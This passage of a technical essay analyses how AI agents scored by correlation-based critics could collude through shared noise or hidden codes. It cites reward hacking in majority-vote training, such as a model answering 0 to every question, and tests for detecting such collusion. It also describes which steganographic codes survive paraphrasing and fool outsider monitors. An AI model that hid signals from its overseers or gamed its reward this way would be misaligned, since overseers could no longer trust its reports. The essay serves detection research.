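Agents could still gain from a signal that the critic can read and people don't notice. Chu and colleagues showed that they could make CycleGAN's second network produce any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map, and the map still looked the same to a person. It is less clear how far this applies to reports, because a signal in text has to consist of visible characters or words. Readers may still not realise that the choice of words carries a signal.

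### Signals before the report

If agents exchange the signal beforehand, the critic doesn't need to read it. Suppose Anna and Ben are referees with a list of 16 stock criticisms, such as "the experiments are too small". For each paper, Anna picks one at random and tells Ben, and both include that criticism in their reviews. Each review looks normal on its own. If the critic detects the match, and the rest of each review doesn't depend on which criticism Anna picked, the referees' score rises by log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A person could expose them by checking the criticism against the paper, but not by looking for a code.

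The capacity of the channel limits what they can gain. Let M be Anna's message to Ben about an item, and let C be any private coin she uses. Ben's report can depend on his signal Y and on M, so by the data processing inequality their score is at most

I(X,C;Y,M) = I(X,C;Y) + I(X,C;M|Y) ≤ I(X;Y) + H(M)

A message of *k* bits per item can therefore add no more than *k* bits to the score. If the reports are yes/no verdicts, Anna can send her verdict for Ben to copy. Their score rises from 0.32 bits to 1 bit, and each is still right 90% of the time.

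Limiting the channel protects the score less than this suggests, because the bound includes everything the agents already share. If both agents can see each paper's title, the title is part of both X and Y. They then need only one message, sent before they start, to agree on a rule for choosing a stock criticism from the title.

Agents may be able to coordinate on a rule without discussing it. Ashery and colleagues' agents reached a convention by seeing what their partners had chosen and whether their choices matched. In Dineen and colleagues' basic experiment, feedback on success was enough for some pairs to coordinate, even though neither agent saw the other's private information or the correct answer after a mistake. Similarly, if a designer separates the agents but gives them a score for every item, each can still learn something about what the other wrote.

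### Frozen and trained critics

A *frozen critic* is a model whose weights stay the same while the agents learn. A *trained critic* keeps learning from the agents' reports, either to predict them better or to distinguish same-item pairs from shuffled ones.

A critic can learn Ben's invented words just by being trained to predict reports. After 1,000 pairs of reports, it has seen about 98% of the 256 values at least once. If it has memorized which word goes with which number, the tags add about 7.8 bits to the score. Something similar happened in CycleGAN. As training continued, fainter and fainter patterns were enough to make the second network produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues describe this network as cooperating, since it was learning to respond to the hidden signals.

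A frozen critic can't learn a private code, so agents have to find something it already responds to, such as a copied string or a common topic. But it also can't correct its mistakes. In Robertson and Koyejo's experiments, fixed padding raised some scores even though it contained no information. A critic trained on those reports could learn that the padding never changes and stop rewarding it.

| What both agents do | Score from a frozen critic | Score from a critic trained on their reports |
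|---|---|---|
| add the same text to every report | may rise because of an error | no lasting rise |
| add tags that visibly match | rises | rises |
| add tags that match only by a fixed private rule | no rise | rises once the critic has learned the rule |
| add tags that match by a new random rule for each item | no rise | no rise |
| agree beforehand on ordinary remarks | rises if the critic recognises the overlap | rises |

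The fourth method fails with both critics because a new random rule for each item makes the tags independent, leaving nothing to learn.

A scorer could combine the two approaches by training a critic on reports from unrelated agents and then freezing it. The critic would learn how honest reviews usually overlap, but it could not learn Anna and Ben's private rule. It would still reward their stock criticisms, because honest referees make the same remarks.

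## Whether training on such a score would produce coordination

Agents can share noise and a critic can reward it, but training agents on the score would not necessarily lead them to start sharing noise. Coordination here means that the agents' reports come to depend on something shared and unrelated to quality, whether or not any agent intends it.

The argument that training would produce coordination has six premises:

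1. The critic pays for dependence that has nothing to do with quality.
2. The agents share something that varies from item to item.
3. Their reports have room for it.
4. Training can find the joint strategy, even though an agent that adopts it alone gains nothing.
5. The joint strategy pays better than honest content.
6. Nothing else in the training removes it.

Premises 1 to 3 usually hold for written reports. In Robertson and Koyejo's tests, markers raised all three scores. Agents that read the same item share at least its wording, and a few hundred words can easily hold an 8-bit tag. The other three premises are more doubtful.

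### Training on agreement

The closest evidence comes from language models trained on majority votes. The trainer samples several answers to a question from one model, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every sample that matches it. This resembles scoring reports from copies of one agent without an answer key. Unlike most correlation-based scores, this reward does not subtract the agreement expected by chance.

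In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several small models this way, taking the majority from 16 answers per question. The 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps.

The paper prints two of the model's responses from step 846. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model's reasoning reached the correct amount, 68.4 g. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the reasoning reached the correct formula. Both times, the model then gave 0 as its final answer. The final answer was also 0 in all its other samples, so each earned the full reward. Rahman and colleagues write that the model gave this answer whatever the problem was, but they give no count across the whole set of questions.

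The model could evidently still solve these two problems. The behaviour changed in the final answer, which was the only thing the reward depended on. Once every sample answers 0, GRPO cannot correct the error, because it compares each sample's reward with the rewards of the other samples for the same question, and equal rewards provide no training signal.

The failure occurs in some models but not others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, improved at both maths and science when trained with majority votes, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its reward rose.

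Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, report a milder case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using majority votes in place of the true answers. The share of samples that agreed with the most common answer rose much faster than it did in training with the true answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its ceiling. Training with majority votes still raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, but training with the true answers raised it to 62.7%.

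### What a score would pay for instead of "0"

A mutual information score would be zero for a constant answer of 0, because a constant has no entropy. Qwen's collapse is therefore not an example of a correlation-based score failing. But other strategies produce answers that vary and still agree perfectly.

Suppose two copies of a model agree on half of the questions when they answer honestly, and their honest answers to different questions never match. The table gives their scores under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

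| How both copies answer | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| honestly | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| always 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| last digit of the number of characters in the question | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |
| one arbitrary answer for each question, never used twice | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Training on majority votes rewards the last three strategies equally. Qwen probably learned to give a constant answer because that is the easiest of the three to learn. Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for a constant answer but not for the other two strategies.

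The table also shows when premise 5 fails. If the copies' honest answers agreed on 95% of the questions, honesty would score 0.95 and the last-digit rule 0.90. The incentive to coordinate is therefore strongest on hard questions, where honest answers differ most. Honesty is easier to outscore with yes/no verdicts, where careful reading scores 0.32 and going by length scores 0.50. Under Shannon mutual information, a shared tag raises even the best honest score.

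### Answers that lock in by chance

Training on majority votes tends to produce something like the last row of the table on hard questions. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained models repeatedly on a fixed set of multiple-choice questions. Each vote reinforces the leading answer until the question "locks into" one answer, which the paper defines as a probability of 95%. On hard questions that answer is often wrong. In the question sets where training continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and none later switched answers.

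If two answers start almost level, the luck of a few early samples decides which one wins. In the simplest case, where training on one answer doesn't disturb the others, the runner-up wins with probability

P( Y > gap / (σ√η) )

where Y is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference between the two answers' logits (the numbers that the model converts into probabilities), η is the size of a training step, and σ measures the noise in the votes. If the gap is half as large as the noise σ√η, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. If the gap is twice as large as the noise, the runner-up wins 2% of the time.

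In a real network, an update for one answer also changes the probabilities of the others, because they all depend on the same weights. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to predict which answer each question would lock into. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes, even when up to 64 questions shared the weights.

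Locked answers differ from question to question, so subtracting chance agreement would not remove the reward for them. If training locks half of a pile of essays into "pass" and the other half into "fail", two copies of the model share 1 bit per essay, however bad the verdicts are. The copies need no tag or rule, because their weights contain a verdict for each essay. But this happens only if training repeats the same essays many times, and memorised verdicts would not help on new ones. Hwang and colleagues used majority votes, so we can only infer that a mutual information score would lock in answers the same way.

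### When wrong votes cancel

Majority votes often work nearly as well as true answers for training, even though many of the votes are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why, and its explanation is the best evidence against the idea that agents rewarded for agreement naturally drift into conventions.

Each training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the sum to one set of weights. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect even on its own question. The effect of the errors depends on whether those on different questions push the weights in the same direction.

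Let B be the number of questions in a step and ε the share with wrong votes. Let ρ_g be the average alignment between the correct updates for different questions, and ρ_e the average alignment between the errors. Both are 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. If errors and correct updates are about equally large, the part of the step that goes in a wrong direction, relative to the correct step, is

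R = √( ε (1 + (εB − 1) ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1) ρ_g) )

Wilson and colleagues measured ρ_g = 0.022 for Qwen3-4B-Base on questions where the majority was right. If 30% of votes are wrong and the errors are unrelated, R is 0.21 for a step of 256 questions and 0.04 for a step of 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the correct updates, R is 0.35 for 256 questions and 0.30 for 10,000, so a larger batch hardly helps.

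In all five models they tested, the errors were about as unaligned as those of a random reward, and the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the correct one, within measurement error. They then added errors to the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means they point in the same direction and a negative number means the resulting update points away from the correct one.

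| Share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values above 1 are sampling error.)

Ordinary mistakes on separate questions, then, do not add up to a convention. But a convention such as "long essays pass" applies to many items, so updates towards it would reinforce each other, as the errors from the length rule did. If a model already gives length a little weight, every essay could increase that weight. Updates towards a convention based on a hash of the title would have no common direction if the model does not already compute anything like that hash. Conventions that arise in training are therefore more likely to rest on simple, visible features than on elaborate codes.

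These findings are compatible with Qwen2.5-3B's collapse because the training runs were very different. Wilson and colleagues report on their runs up to step 20, with 256 questions per step. Rahman and colleagues used 64 questions per step from a set of 1,024, so their model had seen each question about 31 times by step 500. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail when training revisits the same questions until the errors accumulate.

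Differences appeared even in the short runs. The most common of 64 answers was correct on 74.7% of a set of 500 maths problems before training, on 77.2% after 20 steps with majority votes, and on 84.5% after 20 steps with true answers. The errors of successive steps also shared a small component, so they added up slightly faster than random errors would.

### Whether learning can find a joint strategy

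Premise 4 requires training to find a strategy that gives no benefit until both agents use it. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) studied a simple version of this problem in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. Anna and Ben mark the same essays in the same order. After each essay, Anna gains a point if her verdict matches Ben's and loses a point if it matches Ben's verdict on the previous essay. Each time, she chooses among four options: report honestly, report the opposite, say yes regardless, or say no regardless.

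A learner has *no regret* if, in the long run, it could not have earned more per essay by sticking to any one option. Feng and colleagues prove that no payment rule based on a fixed number of past essays can guarantee that any two no-regret learners will end up honest. Anna and Ben can agree beforehand on a script that doesn't depend on the essays and still have no regret.

Under the rule above, Anna and Ben can each earn 1 point per essay by alternating between yes and no, as in Frongillo's example. If Ben alternates, each of Anna's four fixed options would earn her about 0. The example shows that a joint strategy can persist as agents learn, but not that they would discover it by themselves.

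Feng and colleagues' other main result favours honesty. It concerns agents who keep a running total of what each option would have earned and choose the options with higher totals more often. Two such agents end up either both honest or both reversing their verdicts. The proof has three main ideas:

- Saying yes regardless never builds up a lead. It gains a point whenever Ben says yes, then loses a point on the next essay because of that same yes. The total stays between −1 and 1.
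- If one agent is mostly honest and the other mostly reverses, both lose points until one of them changes.
- If both are mostly honest, honesty's total grows for each of them, so they become more honest still. The same applies if both mostly reverse.

After Sergey Alexeev found an issue with the published version, Feng and colleagues added the condition that the agents must give up trailing options quickly enough as the lead grows. They also acknowledge that their simulations do not verify the theorem, because the code generated signals that broke one of the theorem's assumptions.

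The theorem does not apply to shared noise, since none of the four options refers to anything that both agents can see. Suppose Anna and Ben can also judge on length, passing long essays and failing short ones. Once Ben does this often enough, Anna scores higher by doing the same than by being honest. Agents who begin by choosing at random have no reason to favour honesty, and training reinforces judging on length faster than it reinforces honesty. Agents who begin mostly honest tend to stay honest. A pretrained language model asked to review a paper usually starts by reviewing it, so it is more like the agents who begin mostly honest.

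Adding a tag to an honest report avoids this barrier, because the tag doesn't lower the score even if the other agent adds none. But it also raises the score by almost nothing at first. If two models each independently add a matching 8-bit tag to one report in 1,000, both tag the same item one time in a million, so the average gain is 0.000008 bits. If each adds the tag to one report in 10, the gain is 0.08 bits. Training would therefore amplify the tag far more readily if both models already used it often.

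Stronger models may not need to start with such a habit. A model that understood the score could work out which rule a copy of itself would probably choose. In Dineen and colleagues' games, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents developed a code from feedback about success, without any change to their weights. But those games rewarded communication directly, while a correlation-based score also rewards honest reports.

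### What else in training could prevent it

Trainers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is a coefficient times the divergence between the old and new output distributions. Rahman and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001, and Qwen2.5-3B still collapsed.

Such a small penalty has little effect on an agent that adds a tag to its output. If the original model would have written a particular 8-bit tag with a probability of one in a million, always writing it adds ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 to the divergence. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.014, while the tag adds up to 8 bits to the score. The coefficient would have to be at least 0.58 to cancel a gain of 8 bits, and a coefficient that large would also hold back useful changes.

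Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the model's samples contain very few distinct answers. Their full method, which also changes how the votes are counted, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 22.1% to 23.5%. The weight never becomes negative, so reducing it slows the drift towards agreement without reversing it. The reduced weight also slows learning on questions where the samples agree because they are right.

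Another method, CoVo, rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it, had already included the example of a model exploiting a majority vote by answering "0" to every maths problem. At each step of the reasoning, CoVo checks whether the model gives its final answer a higher probability than the answers from its other samples. It should therefore give a lower reward to a final 0 that contradicts the preceding steps. But if every sample ends in 0, there is no other answer to compare it with. CoVo also includes a bonus for unlikely steps, to keep the samples varied.

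Earlier training can also matter. Rahman and colleagues further trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on mathematical text and then on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. This model improved under reinforcement learning with majority votes, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. They attribute the difference to how well a model's reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning begins. None of these measures targets agreement that comes from a shared rule, so they may not remove it.

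### Training on a peer prediction score

Qiu and colleagues trained a language model on a peer prediction score instead of majority votes. They first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To reverse this, they trained it on the 120,000 pairs of answers described earlier, which they ranked with an expert of 135 million parameters. The questions came from a collection of 37,079 in 85 subjects. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the judgements of a model with 7 billion parameters.

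This is good evidence that a peer prediction score can steer a model towards the truth, even with a very weak expert. Qiu and colleagues also take it as a sign that the method withstands optimisation pressure, but the experiment applied little of the pressure that might lead to coordination. The training was offline: the participants had written all the answers beforehand, and the model learned to prefer the better answer in each pair without trying new kinds of answer. If none of the 120,000 pairs contained a shared tag, the training could not have rewarded one. Only one of the four participants was told to deceive, so there was no majority of false answers to match.

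*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains several different models together. The models answer each question in turn, and the last one produces a combined answer. The method uses the pointwise mutual information between each earlier answer and the combined one to weight the training updates. The model that wrote an answer also supplies the probabilities used to score it, so training changes the critic along with the agent.

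No published experiment appears to train language models on a cross-agent information score and then look for covert coordination. Kim and colleagues trained agents on such a score in simulated games, but they supplied the shared noise on purpose.

### Copies, separate models and one-off scoring

How easily training can find a joint strategy depends on how the agents are related and whether they learn from the score.

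| Setting | Does one update change both agents? | Do they start with the same habits? | Can they learn from the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies of one model, trained together | yes | yes | yes |
| separate models, trained together | no | partly | yes |
| models from different developers, scored once | no | partly | no |

Copies that train together meet premise 4 most easily. The guarantees against one agent's deviation assume that the other agent's strategy stays fixed, but if Anna and Ben share weights, an update that makes Anna rely on length makes Ben rely on it too. Each update still needs some existing tendency to amplify, but copies have all their tendencies in common, so they don't have to find the same rule by luck. Coordination can also arise when a developer runs the training several times and keeps the model with the highest score. This compares joint strategies directly, so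 it favors a run in which both copies use a tag over one in which neither does.

To coordinate, separate models have to learn matching habits. If there are 256 equally natural ways to derive a tag from a title, two models that choose independently have a 1 in 256 chance of matching. They are more likely to match on length or topic, because every model can see these and there are few ways to use them. If only one model trains while its peers stay frozen and honest, a new tag won't raise its score, however long the training lasts.

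If models from different developers are scored only once, they have no chance to adjust to the score. Any coordination would have to come from deliberate reasoning or from expectations the models already share, though correlated errors could still raise their scores. But if the scoring becomes a regular public ranking, developers who tune each new model to do better on it are training on the score, with one update per release.

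## Tests that tell shared content from shared noise

As Gao and colleagues showed, a scorer generally can't tell from reports alone whether agents read carefully or shared noise. The scorer can learn more by changing part of the task and recalculating the score, or by using information from outside the reports.

### Changing irrelevant features separately for each agent

Anna and Ben can use a piece of noise only if they both see it. The scorer can therefore give them essays with the same text but different identifiers, file names and formatting, and in a different order. If the agents are language models, each should also get its own random seed, the starting value for the random numbers it uses to pick words.

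Suppose Anna and Ben produce their shared coin flip by hashing each essay's identifier. If they are given different identifiers for the same essay, they agree on only half of the essays, and their mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0. Honest readers stay at 0.32 bits. Careful readers who append an 8-bit hash of the identifier fall from 8.32 bits to 0.32, the part that comes from reading. The pair that used the coin on half of the essays falls from 0.56 bits to 0.02, because Anna and Ben now pick their halves independently and are both honest on only a quarter of the essays.

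Twenty essays are enough to tell the two extremes apart. After the change, an honest pair agrees on at least 14 of them 95% of the time, compared with 6% for a pair that relies entirely on the coin.

The scorer should change all the features at once, because agents might use a second feature when the first is missing. If the score falls, the scorer can restore the features one by one to find the cause. The scorer should also assign the variations at random, because if both copies of an essay had the same unusual layout, the reports might reproduce it, and a critic like Robertson and Koyejo's could reward the match.

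The test assumes that the changed features are irrelevant. Formatting can make an argument easier to follow, so an honest pair's score may also change a little. The more serious weakness is that the test can't detect noise in anything that stays the same. If Anna and Ben go by length, or hash the first sentence, they still score 1 bit. The scorer could give each agent a differently worded copy of the essay, so hashes of the text would no longer match. But the agents could still coordinate on the topic, and rewording might make the essay better or worse.

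### Rewording the reports

The scorer can also alter the reports instead of the essays. A language model rewrites each report separately, in different words with the same meaning, and the scorer compares the rewritten versions. Honest reviews should keep most of their score, while a code hidden in the choice of words should disappear. The test doesn't affect yes/no verdicts, so a pair of agents that both report a shared coin flip still scores a full bit.

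Some hidden codes survive paraphrasing. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing limited hidden messages to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, under certain conditions. Even 3 bits is over nine times the information careful readers share per essay in the running example. In Mathew and colleagues' experiments, one-bit codes optimised against a paraphraser survived more than 90% of the time.

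Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on six known codes. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to decide on each loan from its summary. In their data, nationality determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. They then reworded the summaries using two prompts, a milder one to use a standard style and keep every detail, and a stronger one to disrupt any possible code. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

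| How the summary indicated nationality | Original | Mild rewording | Strong rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| headings in capitals or in small letters | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| numbered or dashed lists | 100 | 96 | 74 |
| the word "employment" or the word "job" | 100 | 84 | 38 |
| active or passive sentences | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| a neutral summary, or a sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100 | 100 | 95 |
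| a favourable or an unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last two codes are in the summary's meaning, so a good paraphrase preserves them. Two referees who choose the same stock criticism for a paper are using this kind of code, so rewording their reviews would not expose them.

Strong rewording removed more of the other codes, but it also damaged the content. A language model compared 100 pairs of texts for each code and judged that 16% of the strong rewrites had lost or changed something, compared with 3% of the mild ones. Some rewrites turned annual expenses into monthly ones, a twelvefold error, and others replaced exact figures with vague descriptions. When Anwar and colleagues reworded summaries that contained no code, another model's accuracy on applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%.

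Damage on this scale could make honest agents look suspicious. Suppose 16% of rewrites replace the verdict with a random one. The honest pair's mutual information would then fall from 0.32 to 0.15 bits, even though the agents had hidden nothing.

The score can therefore stay high because there was no code or because the code survived, and it can fall because the rewording removed a code or honest detail. Anwar and colleagues make the same criticism of a test that Anthropic used to look for encoded reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic trained one copy of an earlier model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then compared their performance. A scorer can at least reword reports from unrelated agents who had no chance to coordinate, and measure how much the paraphraser harms honest content.

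### Swapping partners

Agents that learn a private convention together should do worse with a partner that never learned it. Researchers who train agents for cooperative games test for this with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs and compares their score with what each agent achieves in *self-play*, alongside its training partner.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used the card game Hanabi. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, give each other a limited number of hints, and can score up to 25 points together. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. The table gives the average scores.

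| Training method | With the usual partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with usual partners are almost identical, so they can't be used to learn about the conventions. With strangers, standard agents misread each other's hints. One agent hinted at a certain colour to tell a stranger to discard the first card, but the stranger took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

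The same test works for reports. Suppose Anna and Ben learned to base their verdicts on a secret hash of the title, and the scorer pairs Anna with Clara, who trained in a different group. If Clara learned a different hash or reads the essays, she and Anna share 0 bits. If Anna and Clara both read the essays carefully, they share 0.32 bits, the same as Anna and Ben would if they both read carefully.

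The test doesn't detect low-effort signals that strangers also use. If Anna and Clara both pass long essays and fail short ones, their reports share 1 bit even if they have never met. Their scores would fall to 0 only if they were paired with someone who reads the essays, so the scorer needs some partners whose reports it already trusts. Two models that share half of their errors because of common ancestry score 0.53 bits together, and each scores 0.32 bits with a model whose errors are independent.

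#### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' training method, *Other-Play*, discourages private conventions. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together may settle on any of the nine, since those are worth the most. But the nine are interchangeable, so two strangers who each pick one of them match only 1 time in 9 and earn 0.11 on average. They do better if both choose the tenth lever, which earns 0.9 every time.

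To find such choices, Other-Play trains each agent with a partner who sees a randomly relabelled version of the game. It looks for the strategies that maximise

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their expected score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so what one agent sees as red the other may see as blue. This is like giving Anna and Ben different identifiers for the same essay, except that it happens during training, when it removes the reward for learning the convention.

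The method removes only conventions that depend on the relabelled feature. One of Hu and colleagues' agents learned to use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't break that rule. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that the score of Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi fell from 23.98 to 17.36 when the three agents came from separate training runs.

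#### Choosing the strangers

A partner that differs from an agent only in its random seed may have learned much the same convention. Hu and colleagues mention a self-play agent that scored 23.99 with its usual partner and 20.99 with such partners. A small drop in score with them is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether strangers need to differ in more than their random seed. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the learning rate schedule and the number of layers, trained eight agents with each, and kept the 11 versions that played well enough. Pairs that differed only in seed scored 4.89 on average, and pairs from different versions scored 4.85, so the extra variety made no measurable difference. But they tested only one game and one training method, which was designed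 to prevent private conventions, so the result may not hold for agents trained without that protection.

#### Agents that recognise strangers

A low score with a stranger doesn't prove that the usual partners share a convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) studied agents rewarded for doing badly with strangers, which was meant to produce varied strategies. Some of these agents learned a *handshake*. In a cooking game, for example, an agent can put a plate in a strange place and sabotage the game if its partner doesn't pick the plate up. The two agents then score low together, even though their ways of cooking might be compatible.

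To remedy this, Sarkar and colleagues mixed moves from play with usual partners and with strangers, then switched without warning to ordinary cooperation, so that the agent could no longer tell from a handshake which reward to expect. This didn't always work. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), agents trained this way still blocked the plate dispenser when they played with strangers.

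Agents that want a high correlation-based score have the opposite incentive. If Anna can tell that her partner is a stranger, she can read the essays and score 0.32 bits, then go back to using the hash when she is paired with Ben again. The scorer can prevent this by not telling agents who they will be compared with and by scoring the same report against several partners.

### Checking against trusted answers

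If the scorer has a few essays with trusted verdicts, spot checks can detect shared noise as well as motivate careful reading.

Suppose the scorer checks ten of Anna's verdicts and passes her if at least eight are right. An agent that is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. An agent that flips a coin passes 5.5% of the time (56/1,024), and so does one that judges by length, if length is unrelated to merit. With 20 checks and a pass mark of 16, the accurate agent passes 96% of the time and the other two pass 0.6% of the time.

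These figures hold only if the trusted verdicts are always right. Gao and colleagues assume that the trusted evaluators are unbiased but sometimes make mistakes. If a teaching assistant is right 90% of the time and errs independently of Anna, the two agree on 82% of essays, and an honest Anna passes the ten-essay test only 74% of the time.

Agents can also mix noise with honest work:

| Share of essays decided by the shared coin | Accuracy | Mutual information (bits) | Chance of passing ten perfect checks |
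|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 0.32 | 93% |
| 10% | 86% | 0.36 | 85% |
| 50% | 70% | 0.56 | 38% |
| all | 50% | 1 | 5.5% |

An agent that uses the coin on a tenth of the essays is hard to catch, but it gains only 0.04 bits. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes the same trade-off for hidden channels in general, where agents must send less information to make their coordinated behaviour look more innocent.

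Checking agents one at a time misses some cases. Careful readers who append a secret tag pass as often as other careful readers, because the tag doesn't affect their verdicts. Ben also passes if he copies Anna's verdicts, and two models pass if they share their errors. The scorer can detect copying and common ancestry by counting the essays that both agents get wrong. If each agent is right 90% of the time, both are wrong on 1% of essays when they are independent, 5% when they share half of their errors, and 10% when one copies the other. A scorer that flags pairs when both agents are wrong on at least three of 100 checked essays would flag 8% of independent pairs and 88% of pairs that share half of their errors. False alarms would increase if some essays were harder than others, because honest readers also tend to fail on the same hard essays.

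### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues' *steganographic gap* measures how much more useful a text is to someone who can decode it than to someone equally capable who can't. It can detect some codes that survive rewording.

Three agents take part. The *sender* writes a text Z, such as a summary or a chain of reasoning. The *receiver* may know the code. The *sentinel*, or outsider, is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know it. An auditor sets them a task with a known correct answer Y and some background X. The task might be to decide on a loan, with the application as X and a summary of it as Z.

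The gap is based on the usable information described earlier, but it scores the agents' answers instead of their probabilities. V is again the set of methods available to an agent, and u(Y, *d*(X)) is the value of the answer that method *d* gives when the correct answer is Y. If the auditor counts correct answers, u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best average result without the text is

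U_V(Y|X) = max over *d* in V of E[ u(Y, *d*(X)) ]

and U_V(Y|X,Z) is the same quantity when the agent can also read the text. The text's usable information for that agent is the improvement:

I_V(Z → Y|X) = U_V(Y|X,Z) − U_V(Y|X)

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the outsider's:

gap = I_receiver − I_outsider

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap,

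1 − I_outsider / I_receiver

which is the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver can get at. It is 0 if the text helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

#### Coin flips in code

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a puzzle in which a model must track a coin through a series of flips. They trained one model to solve it normally, a second to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails in its reasoning, and a third that could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The sender and the receiver were the same model, which read its own reasoning and then had to answer immediately.

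| Receiver | Outsider | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| four codewords | no codewords | 0.92 |
| four codewords | two codewords | 0.29 |
| two codewords | no codewords | 0.70 |
| any of the three | identical model | about 0 |

In the first row, reading the coded reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the outsider's by about 4. The outsider lacked two codewords in each of the second and third rows, but the gaps between receiver and outsider differ greatly. The number of unknown words doesn't determine the gap, because an outsider may guess some of them from the rest.

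An outsider can also break the code by reasoning at greater length. When Anwar and colleagues made outside models write more when analyzing the two-codeword reasoning, the models decoded "Sun" and "Moon" more often, and the gap shrank.

The gap also appeared for all six codes in the paraphrasing experiment, where the receiver was right 27 to 52 percentage points more often than the outsider. For the code that used a favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts, the gap was 28 points before rewording and 30 after strong rewording.

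#### A code that anyone can read

A different loan experiment shows when the gap is zero even though a model uses a code. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write summaries with a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model then used its own summary to decide each loan. It was right about 90% of the time, compared with the 70% possible from the applicant's finances alone, so the summaries must have contained information about the correct decision.

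The outsider was the same model before this training. After reading the summaries, both models made the right decision 88% of the time. The outsider gained more from the summaries because its accuracy started lower, so the gap was negative. Any capable model can infer a rejection from an unfavorable summary. When the auditor asked for the applicant's nationality instead, neither model could extract it, and the gap was zero.

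Anwar and colleagues note that the model in the experiment that inspired theirs was trained for much longer. It first learned a public code of this kind, then switched to a private one, which did produce a gap.

For a correlation-based score, a zero gap therefore does not rule out shared noise, such as title tags that follow a published rule. The gap measures how private the information is, not whether it concerns quality.

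#### What the gap requires

The auditor needs a task with known answers, and the result depends on the task chosen. In one test, Anwar and colleagues encoded the words in a model's reasoning but not the numbers. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve the maths problem, because the unencoded numbers were enough to solve it, but large when the task was to find remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode".

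Using more tasks helps, but no finite list of tasks is enough. Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any such list, a sender can encrypt a bit unrelated to every task on it. The receiver can decode the bit, but the gap is zero on every task. They also prove that a gap can depend on something missing from the test. Suppose Anna sends Ben a hidden bit that means either "do the same as the next coin flip" or "do the opposite". In a test without the coin, Ben can't use the bit and the gap is zero, but once he sees the coin, he can use the bit to work out what to do.

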